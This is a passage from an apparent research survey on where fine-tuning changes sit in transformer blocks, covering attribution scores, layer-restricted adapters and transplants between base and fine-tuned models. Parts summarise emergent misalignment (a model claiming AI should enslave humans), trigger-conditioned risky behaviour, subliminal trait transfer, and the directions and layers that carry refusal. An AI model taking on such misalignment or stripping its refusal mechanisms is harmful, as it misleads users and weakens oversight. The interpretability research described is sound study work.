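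The approximation fails where a straight line fits poorly. In the redundant version of the toy model, block 3's output stops growing once $g$ reaches 1, and the two earlier blocks together bring $g$ to 2. The gradient there is zero, so both blocks would score zero even though the behaviour needs at least one of them. An edge that helps on some prompts and harms on others can also score near zero, because the formula averages over prompts before taking the absolute value.

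Li and colleagues checked the scores by intervening on the edges. When they kept only the 400 highest-scoring edges and set the rest to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. When they patched those 400 edges with values from corrupted prompts, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 edges chosen at random. The highest-scoring edges therefore matter more than most, but the large drop from random patching means the models also use many edges outside the top 400.

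### Whether the blocks that change are the ones that matter

For each layer, Li and colleagues added up the scores of its edges among the top 400 and compared the total with the change in the layer's attention patterns. The important edges were concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes were. They measured this with a normalised entropy, which is 1 if all layers have equal totals and 0 if one layer has everything. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the entropy would be 0.5 if only four layers shared the total, in equal parts. The entropy ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for edge importance and was substantially higher for the attention changes.

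The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important. CKA, by contrast, showed the largest differences in roughly the last tenth of the stack in every model and task. Li and colleagues conclude that change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance".

This conclusion rests on comparing plots, since the paper reports no correlation between change and importance across layers. The correlations it does report concern whether tasks that share important edges interfere with each other. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at dissimilar tasks, and more so when the two tasks shared more of their top edges. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.5. Llama 3.2 1B lost 99% of its score on one translation dataset after training on film reviews, where the overlap was 34%. It lost only 8% after training on conversational questions, where the overlap was 20%. The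 type of answer could explain much of this contrast, because a model that has learned to reply with a single label will translate badly whatever edges the tasks share. An intervention also provides some evidence that shared components cause interference. Freezing them during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in all nine cases tested, by between 2% and 84%.

The comparison between change and importance has two other weaknesses. First, attention patterns don't measure changes in MLPs, which were overrepresented among the components on the important edges. Second, the importance scores may depend on the method. Li and Subramani used a refined version of edge attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. Its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with a second method's scores for the same example. The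 sets of components the two methods picked for the same task also overlapped less than the sets the first method picked for two different tasks.

Even perfect importance scores would give little reason to expect a close match with how much fine-tuning changed each block, because the scores measure what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, not what fine-tuning added.

### Why change and importance come apart

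If fine-tuning alters a model's predictions without changing its output layer, the final residual stream vectors must differ between the original and fine-tuned models, whichever block caused the difference. The last blocks may also amplify differences from earlier blocks. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) estimated how much each layer amplifies such differences in two Qwen 2.5 models. Apart from a spike at the first layer, the amplification was fairly steady through most layers and then jumped in the last two to six.

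Fine-tuning can also reuse the base model's existing mechanisms. In the toy model, block 3 was essential to the new behaviour although training did not change it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Nikhil Prakash and others, which found that fine-tuning a real model strengthened its existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text instead of building a new one. In experiments by Nepal and colleagues, the blocks that mathematics depends on also stayed nearly the same through several kinds of later training. A small change that sends a stronger signal to such a block could greatly improve performance while scoring low on any measure of change.

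Conversely, a large change can be incidental to the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studied how SFT changed a model's activations on three tasks: logical inference, using software tools and GSM8K. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variation in the change, but the features that aligned best with that direction mostly had little to do with the task. Safety training concentrated its changes in shallower layers than any other task did.

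Ciaperoni and colleagues kept these kinds of evidence apart when they studied a model they had trained on harmful medical advice. They first compared how much each word of a prompt influenced the replies before and after training. For one prompt about a headache, the influence of "mild" grew the most. They describe such differences as "primarily correlational", because a change in which words matter doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. They then measured CKA, which was lowest at the third-to-last layer. Rewording the prompts or repeating the training gave almost the same profile across layers, with correlations of 0.99. They still treated this as a guide to where to look, not as causal evidence, and then patched activations at that layer.

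CKA was a less reliable guide in three larger models trained on the same data. It was lowest at the last layer in all three, where patching is uninformative because it reproduces the other model's output. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the result. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread moved the lowest point in Llama 3.1 8B from the last of its 32 layers to layer 13, a shift of more than half the model's depth.

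A change can also be easiest to read at one depth and most effective at another. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on documents that each asserted a false claim, then compared their activations before and after training at four depths. The words the difference pointed to were most clearly related to the training topic at the last layer. But adding the difference back into the stream worked best at the middle layer for making the model write about the topic.

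The size of a weight change may still be a useful guide to where to train. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) ran ordinary fine-tuning once, then added new trainable weights only to the 9 or 10 layers whose weights had changed most. This worked as well as expanding every layer, with about half as many weights to train. The result doesn't show that choosing layers this way helped, since 9 or 10 other layers might have worked just as well. Wang and Veitch's results with randomly chosen attention heads are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

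## What can be learned by training only some of the blocks

Another way to connect a behaviour to particular blocks is to train only those blocks. Researchers add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions, to one range of blocks and train them on the same examples used in ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating this at several depths shows which blocks can learn the behaviour while the rest of the model stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues' mid-block tuning came from such an experiment. Other researchers have compared several kinds of learning, or shrunk the adapter until it changed a single block.

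Success in this test doesn't mean that ordinary training would put the behaviour in the same place, as Wang and Veitch showed with randomly chosen attention heads. One reason is that ordinary training can divide a change among several blocks. Suppose a behaviour appears once a coordinate $g$ of the stream rises from 0 to 1, and blocks 3 and 10 can both add to $g$. If both blocks are trained, they receive equal gradients and each learns to add about 0.5. If only one is trained, it learns to add the full 1, so training either block alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

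A failure to learn the behaviour is also ambiguous, because the same blocks might have learned it under other settings, such as a larger adapter or longer training.

### Five kinds of learning at three depths

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, tested whether the best depth depends on what the model has to learn. They invented 25 items for each of five kinds of learning, such as 25 new words or 25 facts about fictional places:

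| Kind of learning | Example item | Transfer question | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "Daxel" means bird | What is the daxel that built a nest? (bird) | Is a daxel a chair? (no) |
| Fact | Norvessa's capital is Lumo | Which city governs Norvessa? (Lumo) | Is the capital Merin? (no) |
| Policy | Ask who an email is for if the user doesn't say | A follow-up note with no recipient (ask) | An email to Maya (don't ask) |
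| Cause and effect | Opening valve A lowers the temperature | An operator triggers the valve (it falls) | Something blocks the valve (no effect) |
| Procedure | A device is ready after setup, activation and verification | Someone configured, started and checked it (ready) | Nobody verified it (not ready) |

Each trained model received three scores. Acquisition is its average accuracy on new direct questions and paraphrases. Transfer is its accuracy on questions that use the item in a new way. Boundedness is its accuracy on control questions, which look similar but shouldn't be affected by the new learning.

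The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B. Adapters of rank 8 covered either all 32 blocks or a group of eight near the start, middle or end, so a quarter of the blocks were in none of the three groups. The amount of training differed between the kinds of learning, because Ramnauth and Scassellati first looked for the smallest number of examples per item that brought the all-block adapter close to its best performance. The results are averages over three training runs, with each cell giving acquisition, transfer and boundedness in per cent:

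| Kind of learning | All blocks | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Fact | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Policy | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
| Cause and effect | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
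| Procedure | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

Early blocks learned new word meanings almost as well as the whole stack but scored 44.3 points lower on transfer. If the early adapter had made the vector at "daxel" resemble the one at "bird", the later blocks should have handled new sentences about daxels too. The poor transfer suggests it learned something narrower. Some transfer questions required a yes or no, so part of the gap may come from the form of the answer.

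For policies, the late blocks were better at learning the action and the middle blocks at learning when to withhold it. The late adapter chose the right action 93.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the middle one, but scored 21.6 points lower on the control questions. Measuring accuracy only on requests where the policy applies would have favoured the late blocks and missed their lower control score.

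A model can also score high on boundedness because it has learned little. Before any training, the model scored 100% on the control questions about new words, because it had no new meaning to misapply. For procedures, the late adapter had the best boundedness, but it also misclassified 8.3% of finished procedures as incomplete. The all-block and early adapters did this for none.

The results for facts fit poorly with the account that places recall in early and middle MLPs. Hochman and colleagues found that the same Llama model had usually finished the necessary processing of a subject's vectors by about layer 5. Yet training the early group taught it fewer than a third of the new facts, while training the late group taught it about half. Both results can be true, because the blocks that retrieve facts learned over trillions of tokens need not be the ones that can most easily add a new fact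 from eight examples. A late adapter can raise the score of "Lumo" directly, without depending on later blocks to carry the fact to the output, though the experiment doesn't test whether this is why the late group did better.

### Adapter size, repeat runs and other models

An adapter on all 32 blocks has four times as many weights as one of the same rank on eight blocks, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check this, Ramnauth and Scassellati raised the rank of the eight-block adapters from 8 to 32 in one control and lowered the rank of the all-block adapter from 8 to 2 in another.

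Adapter size made almost no difference to how many facts were learned. The late adapter learned 50.1% of the facts at rank 32, slightly fewer than at rank 8, while the all-block adapter still learned 87.2% at rank 2. Spreading a small change over all the blocks therefore worked much better than putting the same number of trainable weights in a quarter of them. The late group also stayed ahead of the early group in both controls, and for policies the middle group stayed more than 20 points ahead of the late group on boundedness.

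The word-meaning result was less stable. In the main experiment, the all-block adapter's transfer score was 44.3 points above the early adapter's. In the control, with the all-block adapter at rank 2, its score fell to 52.9%, below the early adapter's 64.2%. Shrinking the all-block adapter accounts for only part of this reversal, because the early adapter's score rose from 40.6% with the same rank and number of blocks. The early adapter's three control runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Its boundedness for procedures varied between experiments too, at 44.0% in the main experiment and 11.1% in the control.

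Three runs are too few to measure variation this large. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the runs, but resampling three results can't show how much a fourth might have differed. Ramnauth and Scassellati treat their p-values as descriptive for the same reason. The large differences that recur in every version, such as the advantage of training late blocks over early ones for facts, deserve more weight than the smaller ones.

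They then repeated the main comparisons on Llama and four other models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using groups that covered a quarter of each stack. The figures are percentage-point differences:

| Comparison | Models where it held | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: late over early, transfer | 5 of 5 | 7.8 | 63.3 |
| Policies: middle over late, boundedness | 5 of 5 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
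| Procedures: middle over early, transfer | 5 of 5 | 1.3 | 32.4 |
| Word meanings: early over late, acquisition | 4 of 5 | −47.7 | 20.8 |
| Cause and effect: middle over early, transfer | 4 of 5 | 0.0 | 16.2 |

Qwen was the exception on word meanings, where training the late blocks worked far better than training the early ones. Gemma was the exception on cause and effect, but it had hardly learned that task even with adapters on every block. It had received the amount of training that suited Llama, and more training helped it considerably, so its result is weak evidence about depth.

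To compare the influence of the task with that of the model, Ramnauth and Scassellati described each run by how far the three restricted adapters scored above or below the all-block adapter on each measure. The kind of learning explained 25.0% of the variation in these profiles and the choice of model explained 34.2%. The remaining 40.8% includes differences between runs and cases where the effect of the task depended on the model. These results limit how far one can generalize about the depth at which each kind of learning works best. For example, the Llama result for learning new words is a poor guide to teaching Qwen new words.

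### Emergent misalignment from very small adapters

Some behaviours can be learned by training far less than a quarter of the blocks. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe models that learned to write insecure code and then, among other things, claimed that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, according to Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more by type of request than by topic, so training on harmful financial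 advice tends to affect medical advice more than summaries of financial texts.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect in Qwen 2.5 14B. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from the activations of a model trained with a rank-1 adapter, used it to steer the original model, and removed it from that fine-tuned model and two other fine-tuned models.

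In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the answers that another model judged coherent but badly misaligned. The rate of such answers rose sharply after training. Although the adapter had few weights, its effect on the residual stream could still have been large, because the setup multiplied its output by a large fixed factor.

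Rao and colleagues question how stable the effect is. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turned abruptly during training. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first trained on risky advice, but not in the later rounds of safe and risky advice. These results count against a sudden switch between two states, but they don't contradict the finding that a rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce the effect.

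A restricted adapter can also learn something that training all the weights would not. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code using rank-32 adapters on every block, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, the rate was 0.3%. They suggest that a general shift towards a harmful persona is a simple way to predict the training examples better, and that a model with enough trainable weights doesn't need this shortcut. The contrast depends on the data, however, because training all the weights on harmful medical advice produced broad misalignment (around 20%). Their experiment varied the number of trainable weights and not the depth, but it applies to single-block adapters too, so if a tiny adapter makes a model broadly misaligned, the restriction may be part of the cause.

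### One adapter and month arithmetic

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a single block of Llama 3.1 8B to improve its answers to questions such as "What month is four months after June?". They numbered the months from 1 to 12 and tested every question in which the starting month's number and the offset sum to at most 96. The original model got 36.3% right. It made no mistakes when the sum was 12 or less, but many when the answer fell in a later year.

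A rank-1 adapter on the MLP of layer 4, with about 55,000 weights, raised the score to 73.3%. The training was unusual, because it never used the right answers. Earlier research had found that Llama represents a number partly by its position on several circles. On the circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position. Todd and colleagues trained the adapter to move the vectors at layer 18 closer to ideal positions on four such circles, for both the starting month and the offset. They used only questions with sums up to 24, so larger sums tested whether the improvement generalised:

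| What the adapter trained on | MLPs with adapters | All sums | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | None | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers | Layer 4 | 54.3% | 100.0% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| Right answers | All layers | 56.5% | 100.0% | 60.9% | 38.5% |
| Circles at layer 18 | Layer 4 | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| Circles at layer 18 | Layers 0 to 17 | 67.5% | 98.9% | 77.1% | 51.2% |

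The single-block adapter did better overall than adapters on layers 0 to 17, but only because of the largest sums; it did worse on sums from 25 to 48. Its lead is also smaller than it looks, since 73.3% comes from the best combination of settings Todd and colleagues found, and runs with those settings varied by about four points. When they chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, the best adapters trained on circles and the best trained on right answers both averaged 62.8%. The safer conclusion is that training one block can work about as well here as training many.

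The layer sweep is more informative about location. For sums from 25 to 36, training a single MLP on correct answers fixed nearly all the errors at a range of early layers, up to about layer 14, but barely helped at later layers. More than one block can therefore hold the improvement, so it would be wrong to say that layer 4 stores month arithmetic. The successful layers all come before layer 18, where earlier research had located the computation of the sum, and only blocks before that computation can change its input.

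Todd and colleagues also tested how the improvement reaches the output. When they replaced the original model's circle coordinates at layer 18 with those of a fine-tuned model, accuracy rose by only one point. When they instead replaced the coordinates along the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most, accuracy rose to 73.0%. So the improvement passes through the residual stream at layer 18, but mostly outside the circles that the training targeted.

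### How a small change can steer later blocks

The algebra of a rank-1 adapter shows why so few weights can matter. Its two matrices shrink to a column $b$ and a row $a^{\top}$, so for an input $x$ and a scaling factor $s$,

$$(W + s\,b\,a^{\top})\,x = Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\,b.$$

The input affects only how much of $b$ the adapter adds. If $a \cdot x$ is about the same for every token, the adapter adds nearly the same steering vector each time. An adapter on the down matrix of a Llama MLP adds this vector directly to the residual stream.

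Later blocks can turn a small addition into a large effect if they already respond to its direction. Suppose that for each unit of $b$ in the stream, each of 20 later blocks raises the logit of "gamble" relative to "save" by 0.2. One unit of $b$ then raises the logit difference by 4, which multiplies the odds of "gamble" over "save" by about 55, even though the later blocks have not changed. The adapter acts like block 1 in the three-block toy model, which supplies a signal that block 3 could already use.

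Adding a vector in an early block can also have more varied effects than adding it in a late one. A constant vector added by the last block would favour the same tokens on every prompt. If an early block adds the same vector, later blocks read it and can combine it with the text. It can also enter the KV cache, and patching experiments in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggest that prompt tokens carry some emergent misalignment in this way.

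There is direct evidence that an adapter on one block can act as a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose examples share a theme but never state it. In one task, the model learned to always choose the riskier of two options, and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, and had to work out that the city was Tokyo. A third task was to identify the function $3x + 2$. They put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP at a time, and the best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function.

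These adapters mostly wrote along one direction, although a rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions. The vectors that an adapter added at different tokens had cosines close to 1 or −1, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a steering vector instead of an adapter generally worked about as well. When the learned behaviour was a preference for safe options, the logit lens connected the adapter's direction to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had a representation of caution that many later computations used, and that training only had to find it.

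A fixed vector can even produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In one task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present, and adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt was enough to make it do this. The effect disappeared when Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in every layer, so the vector probably changed the queries at that token to make attention pick up the trigger when it was present.

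These experiments are also a reason not to treat the trained location, or even the trained direction, as special. Repeating the training for the same function with different random seeds gave vectors that had little in common. Adapters on all the layers almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, possibly because they overfitted the training examples. If ordinary training of this kind didn't produce the ability, it can't have put it in layer 2 or layer 15.

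If training works by steering, it should succeed only when the original model can already produce the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this prediction. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on outputs that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers from a teacher that loves owls. The student learned a direction close to the one the teacher's instructions had added, and undoing the change along this direction removed more than half of the trait. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the original model prefer those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from lists of numbers either.

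Steering is a less complete explanation for mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors improved results almost as much as full fine-tuning did, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter for Qwen 2.5 32B recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable weights, or about 10 million. A rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices of one Llama 3.1 8B block has only 82,000 weights, so the Qwen adapter must have covered many blocks. Attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive.

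Training a single early block is not always enough either. Earlier experiments had found that subliminal learning could occur when only the first layer of a language model was trained. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that also processes images, using a teacher that preferred pandas. The model picked up the preference when it had adapters on all its language layers. With an adapter on the first language layer alone, the measured effect was −2.58 percentage points, although the model still recognised every animal correctly.

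## Moving a behaviour between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Training only some of the blocks shows what those blocks can learn, but ordinary fine-tuning may put the behaviour elsewhere. To find out where, researchers take a base model and its fine-tuned version and move parts of one into the other. The two models have the same architecture, so every block and every vector from one fits into the other. Researchers can transplant the weights of chosen blocks or patch in activations that the other model computed on the same text.

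The layer swaps in OLMo 2 were transplants of this kind, but they were evaluated with exam scores, which hardly differed between the two versions. Later studies chose behaviours that one version shows often and the other almost never, such as refusing harmful requests or always answering in German.

### What each kind of copying tests

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports copying a single attention head's query, key, value and output matrices from a late checkpoint of a model into an early checkpoint of the same model. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap in the logit difference, in models with 160 million to 1 billion weights. The copied head took the early checkpoint's activations as input, so the improvement must have come from its weights.

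An activation patch, by contrast, can carry over what many earlier blocks computed, as in the toy model. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at one depth, at every position and for every new token, it discards everything the receiving model's earlier blocks computed. As Sharma and Trivedi (2026) point out in *Representational Inertia*, the result is a hybrid model with one version's blocks up to that depth and the other version's blocks above it.

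The direction of the patch matters when a behaviour depends on more than one block. Suppose a researcher tries every depth in a 32-block model, in both directions:

| Changes that the behaviour needs | Fine-tuned stream into base model: behaviour appears from | Base stream into fine-tuned model: behaviour disappears from |
|---|---|---|
| Block 12 only | Block 12 | Block 12 |
| Both block 5 and block 20 | Block 20 | Block 5 |
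| Either block 5 or block 20 | Block 5 | Block 20 |

Sharma and Trivedi patched in both directions. Some behaviours appeared in the base model and disappeared from the fine-tuned one at similar depths, as in the first row. Others needed many more fine-tuned blocks to appear in the base model than base blocks to disappear from the fine-tuned one, as in the second row. A researcher who patched only the base stream into the fine-tuned model would see the behaviour in the second row vanish at block 5 and might conclude that fine-tuning had put it in the first five blocks.

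In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of copying for single attention heads and MLP neurons. They used three Llama models and their instruction-tuned versions, with six instructions whose results are easy to check, such as writing only in capital letters or without commas. For each instruction, they found a direction in the residual stream that represented it. They then copied one component's activation or its weights and measured how much of the gap between the two models closed along this direction.

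For the instruction about capital letters, the activations that closed most of the gap came mainly from attention heads in the middle layers, while the weights that did so belonged mainly to MLP neurons in shallow layers. Removing a few of the attention heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons create a signal, which the heads collect and pass on. Blocks 1 and 3 of the toy model divide these roles in the same way.

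The contrast between heads and neurons is less certain than the contrast between the two tests. When Sun and colleagues transplanted a head, they copied only its query and output matrices, because several heads can share keys and values. The test therefore left out the effect of any change that fine-tuning made to the keys or values. Testing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B took more than five days of computing, so for most purposes they used a gradient estimate that takes about five seconds. Only 53% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in the full test's top 1,000.

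### Refusal as a direction and as a set of layers

Early work on where refusal is located studied models that already refused and did not compare them with their base models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that each chat model tested depended on one direction in its residual stream to refuse requests. Adding this direction to the activations also made the models refuse harmless requests.

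Later studies found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which families of directions could each control refusal. It also describes work that separated recognising harm from refusing, where a direction for harmfulness could be read at the instruction and a direction for refusal at the token after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

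A direction in the stream doesn't identify the block that wrote it, so other researchers looked for where safety behaviour is located in the model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Wei Zhao and others identified a set of "safety layers". Boyi Wei and others estimated that the regions critical for safety make up about 3% of a model's weights, and found that safety and general usefulness were easier to separate in MLPs than in attention.

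Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) argue in *From Detection to Refusal* that refusal is spread over the depth of the network. In six chat models, they found attention heads that respond to harmful words, mainly in the early and middle layers, and MLP neurons and other heads in later layers that push the reply towards a refusal. To test whether the early heads influence the late ones, they took pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ in a single word and swapped only the early heads' outputs between them. In five of the models, inserting the outputs from the harmful prompt into the harmless run closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the two runs in what the late heads added. The reverse swap closed 20% to 35%. In Llama 3 8B the figures were 18% and 0.7%, so its late heads must get most of their information some other way.

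The refusal heads may be found in late layers partly because of how Chu and colleagues selected them. They scored each head by the dot product of its output with the difference between refusing and helpful replies in the stream at that layer. They did not rescale this difference to a standard length, and vectors in the stream tend to grow with depth. A late head could therefore score higher than an early one whose output points just as strongly in the direction of the difference.

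### Transplanting refusal into a base model

Zong and colleagues tested which weights can transfer refusals from a safety-trained model to its base model, using two pairs of models. The first pair is a 28-layer Qwen-based model from DeepSeek and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained further on about 15,000 harmful requests and attempts to get round refusals. The second is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a version of it fine-tuned on a safety dataset.

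From each of three collections of harmful requests, they kept 30 that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. This choice sets the two models' scores to 30 and 0, so a transplant that produces 15 refusals has a share transferred of one half. The totals over the three collections were:

| Weights copied into the base model | Qwen pair: refusals out of 90 | Llama pair: refusals out of 90 |
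|---|---|---|
| All attention | 17 | 5 |
| All MLPs | 63 | 42 |
| First half of the blocks | 29 | 30 |
| Second half of the blocks | 38 | 2 |
| First five blocks | 6 | 1 |
| Middle five blocks | 21 | 0 |
| Last five blocks | 13 | 0 |

Transplanting the MLPs transferred far more refusals than transplanting attention in both pairs. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 new harmful requests, the MLP transplant produced 61 refusals and the attention transplant produced 8. The MLP transplant also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, while no other transplant in this test caused more than 7 of these mistaken refusals.

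Part of the advantage of MLPs comes from their size. In Llama 3.1 8B, they have 4.2 times as many weights as attention, and copying them transferred 8.4 times as many refusals. In the Qwen pair, they have nearly seven times as many weights but transferred 3.7 times as many refusals in the main experiment, so attention transferred more refusals per weight. This comparison is rough because refusals need not grow in proportion to the number of weights copied, but it means the result doesn't establish that refusal is especially tied to MLPs in both models.

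The two pairs also differ in which half of the blocks transferred more of the behaviour. In the Qwen pair, the second half transferred somewhat more than the first, and the gap was wider in the larger test, at 44 against 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all of the transfer came from the first half.

### How prominent are layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into groups of four neighbouring layers and transplanted one group at a time:

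| Layers whose MLPs they copied | Qwen pair: refusals out of 90 | Llama pair: refusals out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 13 | 1 |
| 8–11 | 20 | 3 |
| 12–15 | 13 | 0 |
| 16–19 | 15 | 0 |
| 20–23 | 10 | 0 |
| 24–27 | 9 | 0 |
| 28–31 | (no such layers) | 0 |

Layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way up the model (relative depths of about 0.25 to 0.4), did best in both pairs. To see which groups work well together, Zong and colleagues also built transplants one group at a time, each time adding the group that most increased the number of refusals. They ran this search for each pair on each collection of requests, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six cases.

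The evidence is weaker than six out of six suggests. On one collection, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other groups in the Qwen pair, and no group produced any refusals in the Llama pair. The search broke both ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals instead. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100 and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the small counts may not come from the transplants. The models' outputs are partly random, so the unmodified base model might refuse a few of these requests on a second attempt, and the paper doesn't report a control for this.

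A finer sweep would show whether the peak lies at these layers or only reflects how the layers were grouped. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) used such a sweep to copy layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one. Each transplant had the same number of layers and started two layers higher than the last.

The Llama results are better evidence that the blocks interact than that the behaviour is stored in particular blocks. The eight groups produced 4 refusals in total when transplanted one at a time and 42 when transplanted together. A behaviour that needs changes to several blocks at once would give this result. The base model may have lacked general training in following instructions as well as safety training. According to the paper, the safety-trained version started from the instruction-tuned variant of Llama 3.1 8B.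 If the base model was the original pre-trained one, the transplants also carried parts of that general training, and a small group of blocks might have been too little for it to work.

Adding more groups sometimes lowered the number of refusals. In the larger test, the best six of the seven groups in the Qwen pair gave 64 refusals and all seven gave 61. On one of the smaller collections, the numbers were 24 and 19. Zong and colleagues attribute such drops to interference between blocks. Luck probably contributed, because at each step the search keeps the combination with the highest count, which favours combinations that did well by chance. At the last step only one group is left to add, so the search has no combinations to choose between.

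In other models, refusal depends on layers at quite different depths. The refusal rate of Sharma and Trivedi's hybrids of base and chat models was halfway between those of the two versions at a relative depth of about 0.31 in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, 0.35 in OLMo 2 13B, 0.58 in Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.88 in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that blocks 2 to 11 of Llama 2 7B carried refusal jointly and that no group of up to four blocks accounted for it. Layers 8 to 11 are therefore unlikely to play the same role in all models of this size.

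### Misalignment and backdoors at different depths

A full patch creates a hybrid model, so plotting a behaviour against patch depth also shows what the blocks above the patch can do on their own. Sharma and Trivedi applied this to two Qwen 2.5 models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They fed the original model's stream into the misaligned one at each depth and counted misaligned answers to open-ended questions. The rate fell to almost zero when the patch was about 40% of the way up, and stayed there for patches further up. The top 60% of the fine-tuned blocks therefore produce hardly any misalignment when the blocks below them come from the original model. This is consistent with a signal that starts in the lower blocks, but it doesn't show that the lower blocks are enough without the changes above them. These models also learned the behaviour in the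 ordinary way, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that an adapter on a single block can be enough.

The bad medical advice reverted at nearly the same depths as the broad misalignment. But in the 14B model, patching at layer 20 lowered misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0% while raising the quality of medical advice only to 58 on a 100-point scale, compared with 82 for the original model. The broad misalignment may therefore depend on slightly different blocks from the bad medical advice that the model was trained to give.

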